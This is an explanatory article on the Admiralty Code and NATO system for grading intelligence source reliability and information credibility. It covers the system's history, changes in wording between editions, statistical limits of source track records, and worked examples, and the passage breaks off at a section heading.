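# Admiralty and NATO grading of source reliability and information credibility

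## What the two-part rating is and where it came from

The Admiralty Code, or NATO System, is a two-part scheme for rating intelligence reports. A letter from A to F rates the reliability of the source, which is how far one can trust the person or device behind a report, judging mainly by past record. A number from 1 to 6 rates the credibility of the information, which is how likely the report is to be true. The two are written together, as in B2. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and police departments use the scheme or a version derived from it, mostly for information that nobody can check immediately.

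In this invented example, an informant who works at a foreign port tells his handling officer on Tuesday that a freighter, the *Marisol*, will sail on Friday. The officer sends a short report to headquarters, where somebody has to decide whether to move a patrol ship based on it.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* divides work on such a report into four phases. In the first, direction, a commander wants to know when the *Marisol* will leave, and the staff turn that question into a task for whoever has access to the port. The second, collection, is the officer's meeting with the informant. The third, processing, begins with collation, in which staff register the report and file it with everything else they hold on the ship and the harbour. In the next step, evaluation, a person called the grader attaches the letter and the number. Analysts then pick out the significant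 facts, combine them with other findings and judge what they mean. In the last phase, dissemination, the result goes to the people who need it.

The rating is for anyone who receives the report and has to decide how far to rely on it, usually an analyst first and perhaps the commander later. These readers seldom know the informant. The officer has met him a dozen times, knows why he talks and remembers the week he mixed up two ships, but almost none of that reaches headquarters. The reader there gets a sentence about a freighter and two characters. NATO treats those characters as a measure of how much assurance the item deserves, and expects analysts to make the same appraisal mentally even when nobody records a formal rating.

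### The two scales

The labels below come from the ratification draft of the doctrine edition that NATO published in June 2016. That draft does not define each level, so the last column summarises the fuller definitions that Valentina Dragos copied out for an online forum from STANAG 2511, a January 2003 NATO standardisation agreement on intelligence reports.

| Scale | Rating | Label in 2016 | Meaning under the 2003 definitions |
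|---|---|---|---|
| Source reliability | A | Completely reliable | Proven in use; people can depend on it |
| | B | Usually reliable | Good record, with some doubt left in any one case |
| | C | Fairly reliable | Used only now and then; deserves some confidence |
| | D | Not usually reliable | Wrong more often than right |
| | E | Unreliable | A record that deserves no trust at all |
| | F | Reliability cannot be judged | No record to go by |
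| Information credibility | 1 | Completely credible | A separate source bears the report out |
| | 2 | Probably true | Earlier reports make it likely, but may share an origin |
| | 3 | Possibly true | Little support, but it fits the target's known habits |
| | 4 | Doubtful | Tends to go against those habits |
| | 5 | Improbable | Flatly contradicts earlier reports, or departs sharply from those habits |
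| | 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Nothing to compare it with |

In rating reliability, NATO uses the term "collection capability" where older texts used "source". The newer term covers a radar or a camera as well as a man on the docks. For a sensor, the grader draws on what engineers know about its accuracy. NATO concedes that the rating is partly subjective. It also asks the grader to consider access, such as whether the port informant's job could have let him learn a sailing date.

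Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, a study for the US Army, described source reliability as an estimate of how often a source's reports turn out to be true. Information credibility, which the Army then called "accuracy", is the probability that the reported fact is true given all the other available information. Samet warned against taking the old name to mean that the rating measures whether somebody reported the information accurately. If the harbour master lies about the *Marisol* and the informant repeats the lie word for word, the informant has reported accurately, but the report is still false.

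Any letter can go with any number, which makes 36 joint ratings. Applied to the port, with the definitions of 2003, five of them come out like this:

- A1: The informant is a tried and trusted source. An intercepted message from the shipping line, which owes nothing to him, also gives Friday.
- B2: He has been right in the past, though some doubt remains in any particular case. Earlier reports also pointed to Friday, and they are good enough to make the date likely, but the grader cannot rule out that all of them go back to one dockside rumour.
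- C3: The officer has used him only now and then and has some confidence in him. Nothing much confirms a Friday sailing, but it fits the ship's usual habits.
- E1: He has sold the officer invented stories before, and nobody trusts him. This time the intercepted message bears him out.
- F6: He is a stranger who walked up to the officer on Tuesday, and nobody at headquarters has ever followed this ship.

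The two parts of an E1 rating are compatible. The reader can believe that the *Marisol* will sail on Friday, because the intercept supports it, and still distrust the man. But the reader still doesn't know why a habitual liar told the truth. *The Admiralty Code* (Hanson, 2015), which recommends the scheme to students for sorting claims on the internet, likewise advises that when a source with a bad history makes a plausible claim, rated E2, the inquirer should look closely at the source's motive for informing.

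Hanson finds ratings easier to judge when the letter and number match. He would accept A1 and B2, reject D4 and E5, and treat C3 as borderline. Other combinations are harder. B5, a very surprising claim from a normally reliable source, calls for caution and an open mind until more information arrives. If that claim and a few more prove wrong, the source may have to drop from B to C. The letter therefore changes as past reports are confirmed or disproved, and the port informant's B summarizes how accurate his earlier sailing dates were. Hanson leaves users to decide which of the 36 combinations to accept, reject or investigate further, but he warns them against excessive caution, since someone who reserves judgement on everything except A1 and E5 will avoid mistakes but probably never make a decision.

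F and 6 both mean that the grader has no grounds for a judgement, although the layout misleadingly puts them at the bottom of their scales. Under the 2003 definitions, an E source has "proved unworthy of any confidence", which requires a bad record, while an F source has never been used before. A reader who takes F to be one step worse than E will therefore trust a source with a bad record over an untested one. Similarly, a 5 requires evidence against the report, such as a photograph of the *Marisol* in dry dock with her propeller off, but a 6 means that there is nothing to compare the report with. Hanson suggests treating F6 as "not yet on the scale".

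The 2003 NATO agreement, in the copy that Dragos posted, misleadingly suggests that 6 is the lowest grade by reserving it for cases in which the grader cannot accurately use a "higher rating". However, the agreement also gives a correct example, in which a report from a usually reliable source is graded B6 because nobody can compare it with anything. That grade does not discredit the source or the report. The port informant's report would be graded B6 the first time he reported on a ship that was new to everybody.

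The joint rating applies to a single report. NATO has separate scales for the finished assessment, which may rest on dozens of reports: high, moderate or low confidence, and five bands of probability that run from "highly unlikely" (less than 10%) to "highly likely" (more than 90%). An analyst might receive the port report as B2, compare it with the intercept and a satellite image, and tell the commander with high confidence that a Friday sailing is highly likely. The grader's "probably true" sounds like the analyst's "likely", but it rates only the information in one report.

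### Why the two ratings must stay apart

Under the 2003 agreement, reliability and credibility "must be considered independently of each other". In 2016 NATO softened "must" to "should" and explained that the purpose is to keep either rating from influencing the other. The rule is older than both texts, and Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, finds it in Field Manual 30-5, the US Army's manual on combat intelligence.

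Suppose the port informant has an excellent record and this week passes on a thin rumour. A grader who thinks well of him may rate it 2 when the evidence supports a 4. If a known liar has for once seen the sailing order, the grader may remember his earlier inventions and rate his true report 5, or improbable.

The reader cannot detect either error. If the grader gave the report a better number because the informant is reliable, a reader who sees B2 will unknowingly count the informant's record twice, once in the letter and once in the number. If the grader kept the two judgements separate, the reader knows what went into each and can combine them. This is the main advantage of two characters over one. A single grade for how much to believe the report would be simpler to read, but nobody could tell from it whether the report was a rumour from a trusted source or a document from a liar.

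The rule applies only to the grader's work, so the reader is free to use both ratings. A source earns a B by sending in reports that mostly prove true, so over a year of grading, better letters will tend to appear with better numbers even if the grader never lets the letter affect the number. A match between the two therefore doesn't prove that the grader broke the rule, though studies of real and simulated grading give other reasons to doubt that graders follow it.

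Hanson describes a case in which separating the two ratings matters. In November 1941 the Australian cruiser HMAS *Sydney* disappeared with her whole crew. The only witnesses were survivors of the *Kormoran*, a German raider disguised as a Dutch merchant ship, who told their captors that the two ships had sunk each other. Their interrogators suspected a war crime and threatened to charge some of them, which gave them a motive to lie. Hanson thinks a grader might have rated them D or E as sources.

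Their account contained many claims, and Hanson would give these quite different numbers even though they came from one source with one letter. Much of the account was plausible but impossible to verify, and he would rate those parts no higher than 3. He would rate two parts very low. The Germans said that *Sydney* had come within about 1,000 yards of an unidentified ship, although her navy's procedure was to stand off at a safe distance and send a launch. They also said that she had steamed away on fire and vanished without exploding, yet none of her crew had got off alive.

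The public and the searchers made no such distinctions. They trusted the Germans so little that several expeditions looked for the wrecks far from the position the *Kormoran*'s captain had given, on the theory that he had named it to mislead them. But the position was a separate claim, and the oddities in the story of the battle had no bearing on it. Searchers found both wrecks in March 2008, in the area the Germans had described. Hanson is lenient towards the doubters and thinks that, before then, it was most reasonable to admit that nobody knew what had happened. That seems fair for the battle as a whole, but it is harder to defend for the decision about where to search, because a low opinion of the source had replaced any judgement of the claim.

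### From the Admiralty to NATO

The usual account is that the scheme originated during the Second World War in the Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy. The documentation for this is thin. Hanson says in one sentence that the Admiralty first used the code to assess evidence for naval intelligence, without citing a source or naming an inventor. Later papers cite Hanson for this, so the number of papers that repeat the claim is a poor guide to how well established it is.

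A more specific account, which goes back to Ewen Montagu, credits Rear Admiral John Godfrey, the wartime Director of Naval Intelligence. Montagu was well placed to know. According to *Derek Law's Bibliography*, he served in the Division's Section 17-M, where he dealt with decoded signals, deception through double agents and liaison with other intelligence services, and he published a memoir in 1977. But he was also Godfrey's subordinate. On the scheme's own credibility scale, the attribution would probably rate no better than a 3, because nothing contradicts it but no independent source confirms it.

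The Division's reasons for wanting such a code have to be inferred. Donald McLachlan, who served on Godfrey's staff from 1940 to 1945, published a history of the Division in 1968 called *Room 39*, after its central office. Kirkus Reviews described that room as the hub into which "tons of information" poured for sifting and evaluation. McLachlan had to write without the official files because the thirty-year rule still closed the archives, as Peter Fleming (1968) noted in his review, *Silent service*. An office that received both decoded signals and agents' gossip would have had an obvious use for a shorthand that rated the source's record separately from the merits of the claim. That makes the naval origin plausible, but it does not show who thought of splitting the rating in two or what had gone wrong before.

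The rating's American history is better documented. The two-part rating appeared in a US Army manual in 1951. By February 1971, it was in Field Manual 30-5 with the letters and labels that NATO still used in 2016, apart from small changes to the number scale. In 1975, Samet described it as the standard system, widely used in the Army and in other organisations, including NATO.

Although the ratings were widely used, officers often could not recall their exact wording. Samet gave 37 Army captains, all near the end of a career course in military intelligence, a quiz in which they filled in missing words from the labels. They scored 64% on average. Those who had worked with the ratings before the course averaged 71%, and the others averaged 55%. The test was strict, since it asked for exact words and gave only half a point for a near miss. Still, an officer who cannot recall how a D differs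 from an E will have trouble using the distinction, because the labels are all that a reader gets.

NATO restated the scheme in a 2003 agreement. The US Army kept it in Field Manual 2-22.3 (2006), its manual for collecting information from human sources. In its 2016 doctrine, NATO gave the scheme the form shown in the table. Police forces also adopted it, and British police later reworked it into their own scales. Researchers have proposed replacements for the NATO scales.

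### How the wording changed

The letters and numbers are almost the same as in 1971, but the wording of their definitions has changed, and in a few places the new wording would change the rating a report receives.

In 1971 and again in 2003, a 1, the top of the number scale, meant "Confirmed by other sources". Icard prints another set of definitions, close to those of the American forces, in which a 1 means "Confirmed by other independent sources" and the report must also agree with other information on the subject. In 2016 NATO changed the label to "Completely credible", which describes a degree of belief rather than a test that the report has passed. Under the new label, read by itself, a single informant with a perfect photograph of the *Marisol*'s sailing order could earn a 1 without the second source that the older wording required.

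The old label for a 1, "confirmed", did not clearly belong on the same scale as the steps from 2 to 5, which run from probable to improbable. Samet asked whether a 1 always implied greater accuracy than a 2, since a few sources might confirm each other on something highly improbable. The 2016 label removes that problem. It may also suit reports about the future, for which NATO observes that analysts rarely use the word "confirmed". On Tuesday, for example, a source can confirm a plan to depart on Friday, but not the departure itself. The drawback is that graders no longer have a reminder in the label to look for a second source.

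A less visible difference concerns the number 4. In the 2003 agreement, a doubtful report is one that "tends to conflict" with what the target has done before. In the definitions that Icard prints, a 4 is unconfirmed and possible, with "no other information on the subject". If the informant reports on a ship that nobody has followed, a grader using the 2003 NATO wording has no known pattern to compare the report with and should write 6. Under the other wording, the same lack of information points to a 4, and 6 is left for cases in which there is no basis for evaluation. A reader who did not know which definitions the grader had used could think a 4 meant that the report conflicted with the target's past behaviour, when it meant only that there was no other information.

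The definitions of the letters changed in a similar way. In 2003 NATO defined an A source only as one that people can depend on with confidence. Icard's set requires that there be no doubt about the source's "authenticity, trustworthiness, or competency", and also a history of complete reliability. NATO's 2003 definition of F covered sources that nobody had used before, while Icard's set applies F whenever there is no basis for evaluating the source, which could include an informant who has reported several times without anyone learning whether he was right.

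The older ratings can still be useful, but B4 may mean different things in different archives. The 2016 text makes this harder to notice because it labels the levels without defining them, so each grader has to define them from training or common sense.

The 2016 edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* is no longer in force. A standards catalogue marks it inactive and lists two restricted successors, dated 30 November 2021 and 4 May 2022. A March 2002 edition was also restricted, so the 2016 edition is the only one listed that circulates openly. Researchers therefore still use its wording, and outsiders cannot tell whether NATO has since changed the scales.

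The scheme has also entered discussions of cyber-security, where organisations warn each other about attacks and each recipient must decide which warnings to act on first. Kantor, Egan and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment*, a study with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, looked for ways to attach a statement of confidence to such warnings. Their search for models in other fields seemed always to lead to the intelligence community, and they included the Admiralty Code in their review. They found no established practice among cyber-security staff, although nearly everyone they consulted wanted a standard code.

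Some of those staff were already assessing either the source or the information, without using the notation. One policy expert told Kantor and colleagues that examining the sources matters more than examining the data, because attackers can easily manipulate data. This is an argument for the letter, which rates the source. Another, who worked for a state government, rated warnings high, medium or low. A warning was high if analysis had confirmed it or several sources had detected it, and medium if it came from a single source. The high rating is close to the old meaning of the number 1, but the scale doesn't account for the record of whoever sent the warning.

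## Grading the source

To choose a letter for the *Marisol* report, the grader first has to decide whose reliability the letter will describe. The grader then finds out what that source reported before and which of those reports anyone later checked, and picks the letter whose definition fits best.

### Who counts as the source

Suppose a clerk in the harbour office reads a sailing order and tells an informant, who tells his handling officer, whose agency sends the report to headquarters. The reliability letter could describe the clerk, the informant, the officer or the agency. NATO's 2016 term, "collection capability", does not settle which, because elsewhere in the same doctrine NATO uses it for whole units and commands as well as single assets. The practical choice is the informant, since he is the one the officer keeps a file on.

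Irwin and Mandel (2019) criticized the 2003 NATO standard for not separating people who observed something from people who only heard about it. In *From Unreliable Sources*, a critique of how intelligence services judge human sources, Tucker (2023) cites them and proposes that analysts trace a report back to its origin, estimate how reliably each person passed it on, and multiply the estimates. Under this method, a reliable source cannot make up for an unreliable link earlier in the chain. In his example, a source with a reliability of 0.9 relays information that came through a link with a reliability of 0.5, so the report has a reliability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

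Tucker uses "reliability" to mean the share of the original information that reaches the final recipient, so 0.45 is not always the probability that the report is true. On a question with only two answers, such as whether the ship will sail this week, two mistakes cancel out. If the figures are each person's chance of passing on the right answer, both are right 45% of the time and both are wrong 5% of the time, so the final answer is right 50% of the time. This is no better than a coin toss, because a clerk who is right half the time on yes-or-no questions provides no information. Two mistakes about a date will seldom lead back to the right day, so the product is a fair guide for a sailing date.

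The grader should not multiply if the informant's record already covers the whole chain. If his earlier sailing dates all came from the same clerk, his record already includes the clerk's mistakes, and multiplying would count them twice. But if this week's date came from a barman he has never mentioned before, his success with the clerk's dates is little evidence that this one is right. The grader therefore needs to know at least whether a report is first-hand. Kantor and colleagues recommended something similar for cyber-security: labelling every warning as either the first report of an incident or one derived from an earlier report.

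Unlike an informant, a camera on the quay has no motives, and engineers can test it on hundreds of ships before anyone depends on it. But tests in clear weather do not show how well the camera performs in fog, and a false name on the hull could fool an analyst in any weather. NATO therefore wants commanders and their staff to understand each capability's limitations and how easily an opponent could deceive it.

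### What the letter measures

Suppose the informant has given 40 reports over a dozen meetings. Someone later checked 10 of them, all about sailing dates, and found 9 correct. The wrong one came from the week when he mixed up two ships. Under the 2003 definitions that Dragos posted, he is a B, a source who has been right before but about whom some doubt remains. Under the fuller definitions that Icard prints, he is a B only if the grader has no more than minor doubt about whether he is genuine, trustworthy and competent. If he has gambling debts and the agency pays him by the report, the grader's doubt may be more than minor, in which case he is a C on the same record.

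The letter therefore mixes past accuracy with judgements about the person. In its 2016 text, NATO also tells the analyst to consider access, but does not specify whether poor access should lower the letter or the number. Writers also disagree on what the letter is meant to measure. Icard describes it as an estimate of the source's honesty, while Samet treats it as an estimate of how often the source's reports are true.

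An honest source can still be wrong. A cook in the port canteen may faithfully repeat whatever the dockers say at lunch. The OSINTion's *Source Reliability Is Not a Property of the Source*, an article for investigators, warns that a reliable source without direct access will provide sincere but wrong information. An honest night watchman may stand ten yards from the ship and still be unable to tell one freighter from another. A harbour master who wants to mislead the navy has excellent access, and can use it to invent a date that fits everything the navy already knows.

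Tucker adds the case of a source who tries to lie but delivers the truth. A mole in an enemy service asks an unsuspecting colleague to pose as a double agent and feed the other side false information. The mole gives him material that is true and valuable, and the colleague passes it on believing it is false.

Icard's definitions fit some of these people badly. An E source lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competency, and has a history of invalid information. The harbour master is genuine and competent, so on a literal reading he cannot be graded E, however often he lies. He cannot be graded D either unless he has provided valid information in the past.

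If the cook and the harbour master both get a D, headquarters also can't tell that they need different handling. The officer might get good reports from the cook by asking only about what happens in the canteen, but changing the questions won't make the harbour master honest.

Some researchers would split the reliability letter into separate judgements. In a scheme by Tecuci and colleagues (2016), which Tucker describes, analysts assess a source's competence separately from his credibility, which here refers to the person rather than the report. Competence covers his access and his ability to understand what he perceives. Credibility covers whether he says what he believes, whether he forms beliefs objectively and how well he can observe. *Credibility Models* describes software for combining intelligence on terrorism. The software also keeps separate hypotheses about a source's objectivity,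 competence, accuracy, reliability and veracity, and treats every new report as evidence about them.

Tucker doubts that any such list can be complete, since some influences affect only one or a few testimonies. He also thinks a source need not understand a message to pass it on accurately, and his example of the mole's colleague shows this. But graders will rarely know that such an operation is under way, and an ordinary informant's confusion about what he saw is still a good reason to doubt him. A grader who can give only one letter can at least add a few words, such as "honest, but repeats hearsay".

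### How much a short record can show

A source's record is easier to evaluate if, like Samet, one considers only accuracy. The informant's 9 correct reports out of 10 suggest an accuracy of 0.9, but with so few reports, that figure could be far off by chance. A standard calculation assumes that, before anyone checked a report, every accuracy from 0 to 1 was equally likely. If *k* of *n* checked reports prove correct, the estimated accuracy is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which in effect adds one correct report and one false one to the record. For the informant this is 10/12, or about 0.83.

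The same assumption gives a range around the estimate. If the informant's true accuracy is *p*, his chance of getting 9 right and 1 wrong is proportional to *p*⁹(1 − *p*). The probability that his accuracy is below *x* is the area under that curve from 0 to *x*, scaled so that the whole area is 1, which is 11*x*¹⁰ − 10*x*¹¹. This equals 0.025 when *x* is 0.59 and 0.975 when *x* is 0.98, so there is a 95% probability that his accuracy lies between 0.59 and 0.98.

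| Checked reports | Correct | Estimated accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.16 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.998 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.89 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

A source with 90 correct reports out of 100 has the same success rate as the informant, but an interval less than a third as wide. The chance that his true accuracy is below 0.8 is about 1 in 200, compared with about 1 in 3 for the informant. Both men would probably get a B, and the reader couldn't tell from the grade whether it was based on ten reports or a hundred.

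A short record can still narrow an informant's grade. If nine of his ten reports were right, there is less than a 1% chance that he is wrong more often than he is right, so the grader can safely rule out a D under the 2003 definitions, though ten reports cannot show whether he deserves an A, a B or a C. Tucker therefore goes too far in arguing that grading by frequency is very difficult, if not impossible, for most human sources because their records are too small to give statistically meaningful figures.

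They cannot show that a source is "completely reliable". Even ten correct reports out of ten are compatible with an accuracy of 0.72. On the same starting assumption, a source needs 28 correct reports in a row before the grader can be 95% sure that his accuracy is above 0.9, 58 for 0.95 and 298 for 0.99. A camera could meet that last standard in trials, but hardly any informant will have 298 checked reports. For a person, an A can only mean that nobody has caught him in an error and that those who know him see no reason to expect one. That is worth knowing, but it does not guarantee that his next report will be correct.

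### How a record misleads

The calculation treats each report as equally likely to be right and the checked reports as typical of the rest. Neither assumption usually holds for an informant's file.

The grader knows how accurate the sailing dates were because a patrol boat could watch the quay. The informant's other 30 reports covered cargoes, crews and the harbour master's private loyalties, and nobody checked them. If he was right in only half of those, he was right in 24 of 40 reports overall, or 0.6 rather than 0.9. NATO doctrine partly addresses this problem by calling for a feedback mechanism when staff send intelligence out, and for an audit trail that lets analysts go back to the collectors. If the officer learns what became of each report, and also records the ones that nobody could check, the grader can see how few of the reports support the letter grade.

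It is less clear what should count as a check. Bovens and Hartmann, whom Tucker cites, infer a source's reliability partly from how well his reports agree with those of others. Tucker rejects this method because an adversary can plant several false sources that support one another, making them all look reliable. The danger is real, but intelligence staff often have only other reports to compare with, so a grader who refused all such evidence would have little left. A reasonable compromise is to count agreement only when the other report came from something the source and his friends could not have influenced, such as the patrol boat's own log.

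Easy reports also inflate a source's record. Suppose 8 of the informant's 10 dates concerned a ferry with a published timetable, and he got all of those right. On the two ships without a timetable, he was right once and wrong once. His estimated accuracy for reports like the one on the *Marisol* is therefore 0.5, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.91. A grader can correct for easy reports by estimating how often someone with no inside knowledge would have been right, and giving the source credit only for doing better.

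An informant who is accurate on one subject may also be less accurate on another. Suppose customs officers later open the files on six of the cargo reports and find that two were correct. Pooling these with the sailing dates gives the informant 11 out of 16 and an estimated accuracy of 0.67, which describes him badly on both subjects. Separate estimates are 0.83 for sailings and 0.38 for cargoes, or roughly a B and a D. Thagard (2005), whom Tucker quotes, defines reliability by topic, as the share of a person's claims on a given topic that turned out to be true.

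Separate grades by subject are the best answer to this problem, but each division leaves less evidence for each grade. The interval for the informant's cargo reports runs from 0.10 to 0.71, so even his D is tentative. Dividing further, by type of cargo or time of year, would soon leave the grader with one or two reports in each class. A split is worthwhile when the grader has reason to expect a difference, for example because the clerk sees sailing orders but not cargo lists. A split by time can be justified in the same way if the clerk retires, since the old record then describes access that the informant no longer has. *Source Reliability*, an online manual for analysts of cyber threats, advises them to reassess a source whenever new evidence about it appears.

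A hostile source can exploit its record. Tucker describes an adversary who supplies true but unimportant reports, each easy to verify, and then slips in one harmful falsehood. After 19 reports, all true, the calculation gives an estimated accuracy of 0.95. The lie lowers it to just 0.91, even though the true reports may have served only to make the lie believable.

Tucker argues that the source's reports of similar importance to the lie are too few to give a meaningful frequency. He is answering the defence that grading by frequency still works because the source has a bad record on those reports. He seems right, because there may have been no such reports before the lie, and no calculation from the record could have warned anyone. The grader has to look outside the record, at what the source stands to gain and what an opponent would gain if headquarters believed him. NATO tells analysts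 to consider a source's motives and warns that analysts are a primary target for deception. Once the lie is exposed, the grader should lower the letter much further than the arithmetic suggests. A report that is merely surprising calls for a different calculation, which depends on how likely the claim was beforehand.

### When F is the right letter

F is the right grade when the grader has no record that bears on the report. Read strictly, the narrower 2003 definition requires the grader to choose another letter after the source's first report, even though one correct result still leaves an interval from 0.16 to 0.99 for the source's rate of correct reports. Icard's broader version is more useful because it also covers a source who has not delivered relevant information in the past. Under it, the port informant could be graded B on sailings and F on the harbour's radar, which he has never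 reported on.

Graders who lack a track record for a source may be tempted to judge it by appearances. Tucker criticises a proposal by Pichon and colleagues (2014) to grade Twitter accounts by features such as their number of followers, how often they post and how many grammatical mistakes they make. A popular, well-written conspiracy theory would score well on such a test. The *Source Reliability* manual gives government advisories an A or B as a rule if their authors are publicly accountable, which is more defensible because those authors have something to lose. But this grades a type of publisher, and a particular office may be much better or worse than its type. The manual recommends an F for anonymous accounts until they have a track record. An account can build one only if it keeps the same name, so a person who uses a new name each time will always get an F.

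An F means that information about the source's reliability is missing, much like the label "untested" that British police now give some sources. It doesn't mean that the source's accuracy is 0.5. The table shows 0.5 only because the calculation began by treating all accuracies as equally likely, and the agency may have better information. If one in three strangers who approached its officers in the past told the truth, one in three is a better starting estimate for the next stranger.

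When a source is graded F, the reader has to rely more on the credibility number and on whatever the grader can add about the source's access and motive. An F1 report may be enough to move the patrol ship, because a separate source supports the sailing date and the stranger's history matters less. With an F3 report, headquarters has a possible date from an unknown man, and should ask him how he knows and, if that is easy, send someone to look at the quay.

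## Grading the report

After choosing a letter for the informant, the grader sets aside the informant's record and chooses a number for the claim that the *Marisol* will sail on Friday. The number depends on whether a separate source supports the claim, whether it agrees with what headquarters already knows, whether it is plausible in itself and whether anything contradicts it.

NATO and the US Army put these questions differently. In the 2003 NATO agreement that Dragos posted, four of the six definitions mention the target's "behaviour pattern", which for a freighter would include its usual sailing days. The Army's manual on human sources, *FM 2-22.3* (2006), adds a test of whether the report is "logical in itself". A report that the *Marisol* will sail on Friday and reach a port 5,000 miles away on Saturday fails that test, even if headquarters knows nothing about the ship.

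### Four versions of the port report

The informant's words are the same in each row of this table. Only the other information at headquarters differs.

| What headquarters already has | NATO, 2003 | US Army, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| An intercepted message from the shipping line that also gives Friday | 1 | 1 |
| Several good reports that point to Friday, but whose origin nobody can trace | 2 | 2 |
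| Nothing at all about the ship | 6 | 4 or 6 |
| A photograph from that morning of the ship in dry dock with her propeller off | 5 | 5 |

The confirmed report gets a 1 because the grader is certain that the intercept and the informant's report have different origins. NATO's definition requires this certainty, which can be hard to reach in practice, but it does not require the grader to be certain of the sailing date.

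The consistent but unconfirmed report gets a 2, because the earlier reports may share one origin. If the grader had no earlier reports and knew only that the ship usually left on Fridays, the NATO number would be 3. Under the Army's wording, the same report could still get a 2, because it is logical and consistent with other information. A 3 from a NATO ally and a 2 from an American unit may therefore be based on identical evidence.

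Under the NATO system, a completely new report gets a 6 because there is nothing to compare it with. The Army's definitions are less clear on this point.

The contradicted report gets a 5, since a ship without a propeller is unlikely to sail in three days. If the only evidence against a Friday sailing were that the ship tended to leave on Sundays, the NATO grade would be 4. The Army's definition of 5 fits less well, because it describes a report that is both contradicted and "not logical in itself", and sailing on a Friday is not illogical. The Army's table has no row for a logical report that other evidence contradicts, so the grader has to choose the nearest one.

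NATO's definition of a 5 also makes the number depend on which report arrived first. Suppose that instead of the photograph, headquarters has an earlier report from a crane driver that the ship will sail on Monday. The Friday report now contradicts "previously reported information" and gets a 5. If the informant had reported first, the crane driver's report would have got the 5 on the same evidence. The grader should therefore reconsider the earlier grade whenever two reports conflict. It also helps to check that they really conflict, since the shipping line may have planned a Monday sailing last week and then changed the date.

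### Why a 1 may be less likely than a 2

A grade of 1, in its old sense of "confirmed", describes the evidence for a report, while a 2 describes how likely the report is to be true. A simple count supports Samet's doubt that a 1 always outranks a 2.

Suppose two dockers who have never met both tell the officer that the *Marisol* is carrying missiles. One freighter in 1,000 on her route carries them, and both men always notice when one does. But each man also wrongly reports missiles on one innocent ship in 20, and their mistakes are independent, so both will wrongly report the same innocent ship one time in 400. Out of 1,000 ships, they will agree on the one that carries missiles and, on average, on about 2.5 that don't. When both men report missiles, they are therefore right only about 29% of the time.

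The two reports have separate origins, so under NATO's 2003 definition the later one gets a 1. The Friday sailing is supported by several good reports that can't be traced, so it gets a 2, although a sensible grader might think it 80% likely.

The Army's definitions do not solve this problem. A report graded 1 must also agree with other information on the subject, so a grader might not give the missile report a 1. But the definitions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 all begin with "Not confirmed", so none of them fits a report that a second source has confirmed.

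Icard tries to make the scale uniform by reading the numbers from 1 to 5 as decreasing degrees of confirmation, from "cross-checked certainty" down to blatant inconsistency with the evidence. This gives the scale a clear order, but "certainty" is far too strong for the two dockers. The grader would be safer stating confirmation and likelihood separately, for example by writing "two separate sources, still unlikely" beside the number.

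### The border between 4 and 6

The Army's wording for a 4, "no other information on the subject", conflicts with a note just before the table in *FM 2-22.3*, which generally assigns a 6 to completely new information. A report of completely new information therefore seems to fit both grades.

The rest of the definition separates a 4 from a 6, because a 4 must also be "possible but not logical". On that reading, a new report is a 6 if it makes sense, as the port report does, and a 4 if it makes little sense. But the version of the definitions that Icard prints leaves out the words about logic, so a grader using that version can't make this distinction.

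Icard's own explanation of the numbers points towards a 6. He describes a 4 as weak consistency with the grader's evidence, and a 6 as a lack of evidence to judge by. There is no evidence about a ship that nobody has followed, so a report on her cannot be weakly consistent with it.

NATO's 2003 wording avoids the problem, because a 4 requires some conflict with known behaviour. A workable rule would be to give a 4 only when the grader can name something that counts against the report. A lack of other information sometimes counts against it. If an aircraft photographs the port every day and no freighter of that name appears in any picture, the grader has a reason to doubt the report. The lack of other reports means very little if nobody watches the port.

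The choice of grade affects how soon an analyst reads the report. An analyst with a hundred reports may well leave the 4s and 5s until last, including a report about a new subject if the grader has used 4 to mean "new".

A 6 can also leave out useful general knowledge. The grader may know nothing about the *Marisol* but know that freighters seldom stay in that port for more than four days. If the ship arrived on Monday, a Friday departure is quite likely. Under a strict reading of NATO's definition, the report is still a 6, because the pattern is based on other ships. The grader can mention the pattern in a remark.

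### Reports that something has changed

The main objection to grading by fit with existing knowledge is that it marks down true reports of change. Suppose the *Marisol* has left on a Sunday every week for two years, then new owners buy her and switch to Fridays. The informant correctly reports the first Friday sailing, but the report gets a 4 or even a 5. A false rumour that she will leave on Sunday as usual gets a 3 or better.

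A report can get a 1 only if it matches something already on file. If staff throw away the first Friday report because of its low grade, a second informant's report of Friday will have nothing to match, and it may mistakenly get a 5 too.

Something like this happened before the Korean War. *The Communist Challenge*, a chapter of James Schnabel's US Army history of the war, describes how Major General Charles Willoughby, head of intelligence at the American Far East Command in Tokyo, handled reports of a coming North Korean invasion. On 30 December 1949 he sent Washington several that pointed to an invasion in March or April 1950, but commented that one was unlikely. In February he passed on two more, one giving March as the date and the other June, and discounted both. On 10 March an agent reported that the North Koreans had put off their invasion until June.

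That report was right, but later in March Willoughby's command expected no civil war in Korea that spring or summer, and thought North Korea would keep using guerrillas and psychological warfare. In Washington, the Army's intelligence chief, Major General Alexander Bolling, noted that the growth of the North Korean army and its troop movements could mean preparation for an attack, but he judged that the communists would hold back in Korea until they saw how they fared elsewhere, particularly in Southeast Asia. North Korea invaded at four in the morning on 25 June.

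Schnabel gives no letter or number for any of these reports, so the case illustrates the reasoning behind a low grade rather than a misuse of the scale. Opinion in Tokyo was also less uniform than Willoughby's comments suggest. Schnabel joined the intelligence staff there in November 1949, and he recalls a major telling new officers at a briefing that the section felt North Korea would attack and conquer the South the following summer. A better grade might not have changed much, because the United States had no plan to resist an invasion even if it had known the exact day. The agencies also dispute how to share the blame. CIA's *The Korean War Controversy* uses declassified documents to answer the charge that the agency failed seriously, though the CIA is not a neutral judge of its own performance.

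### Why existing knowledge still counts

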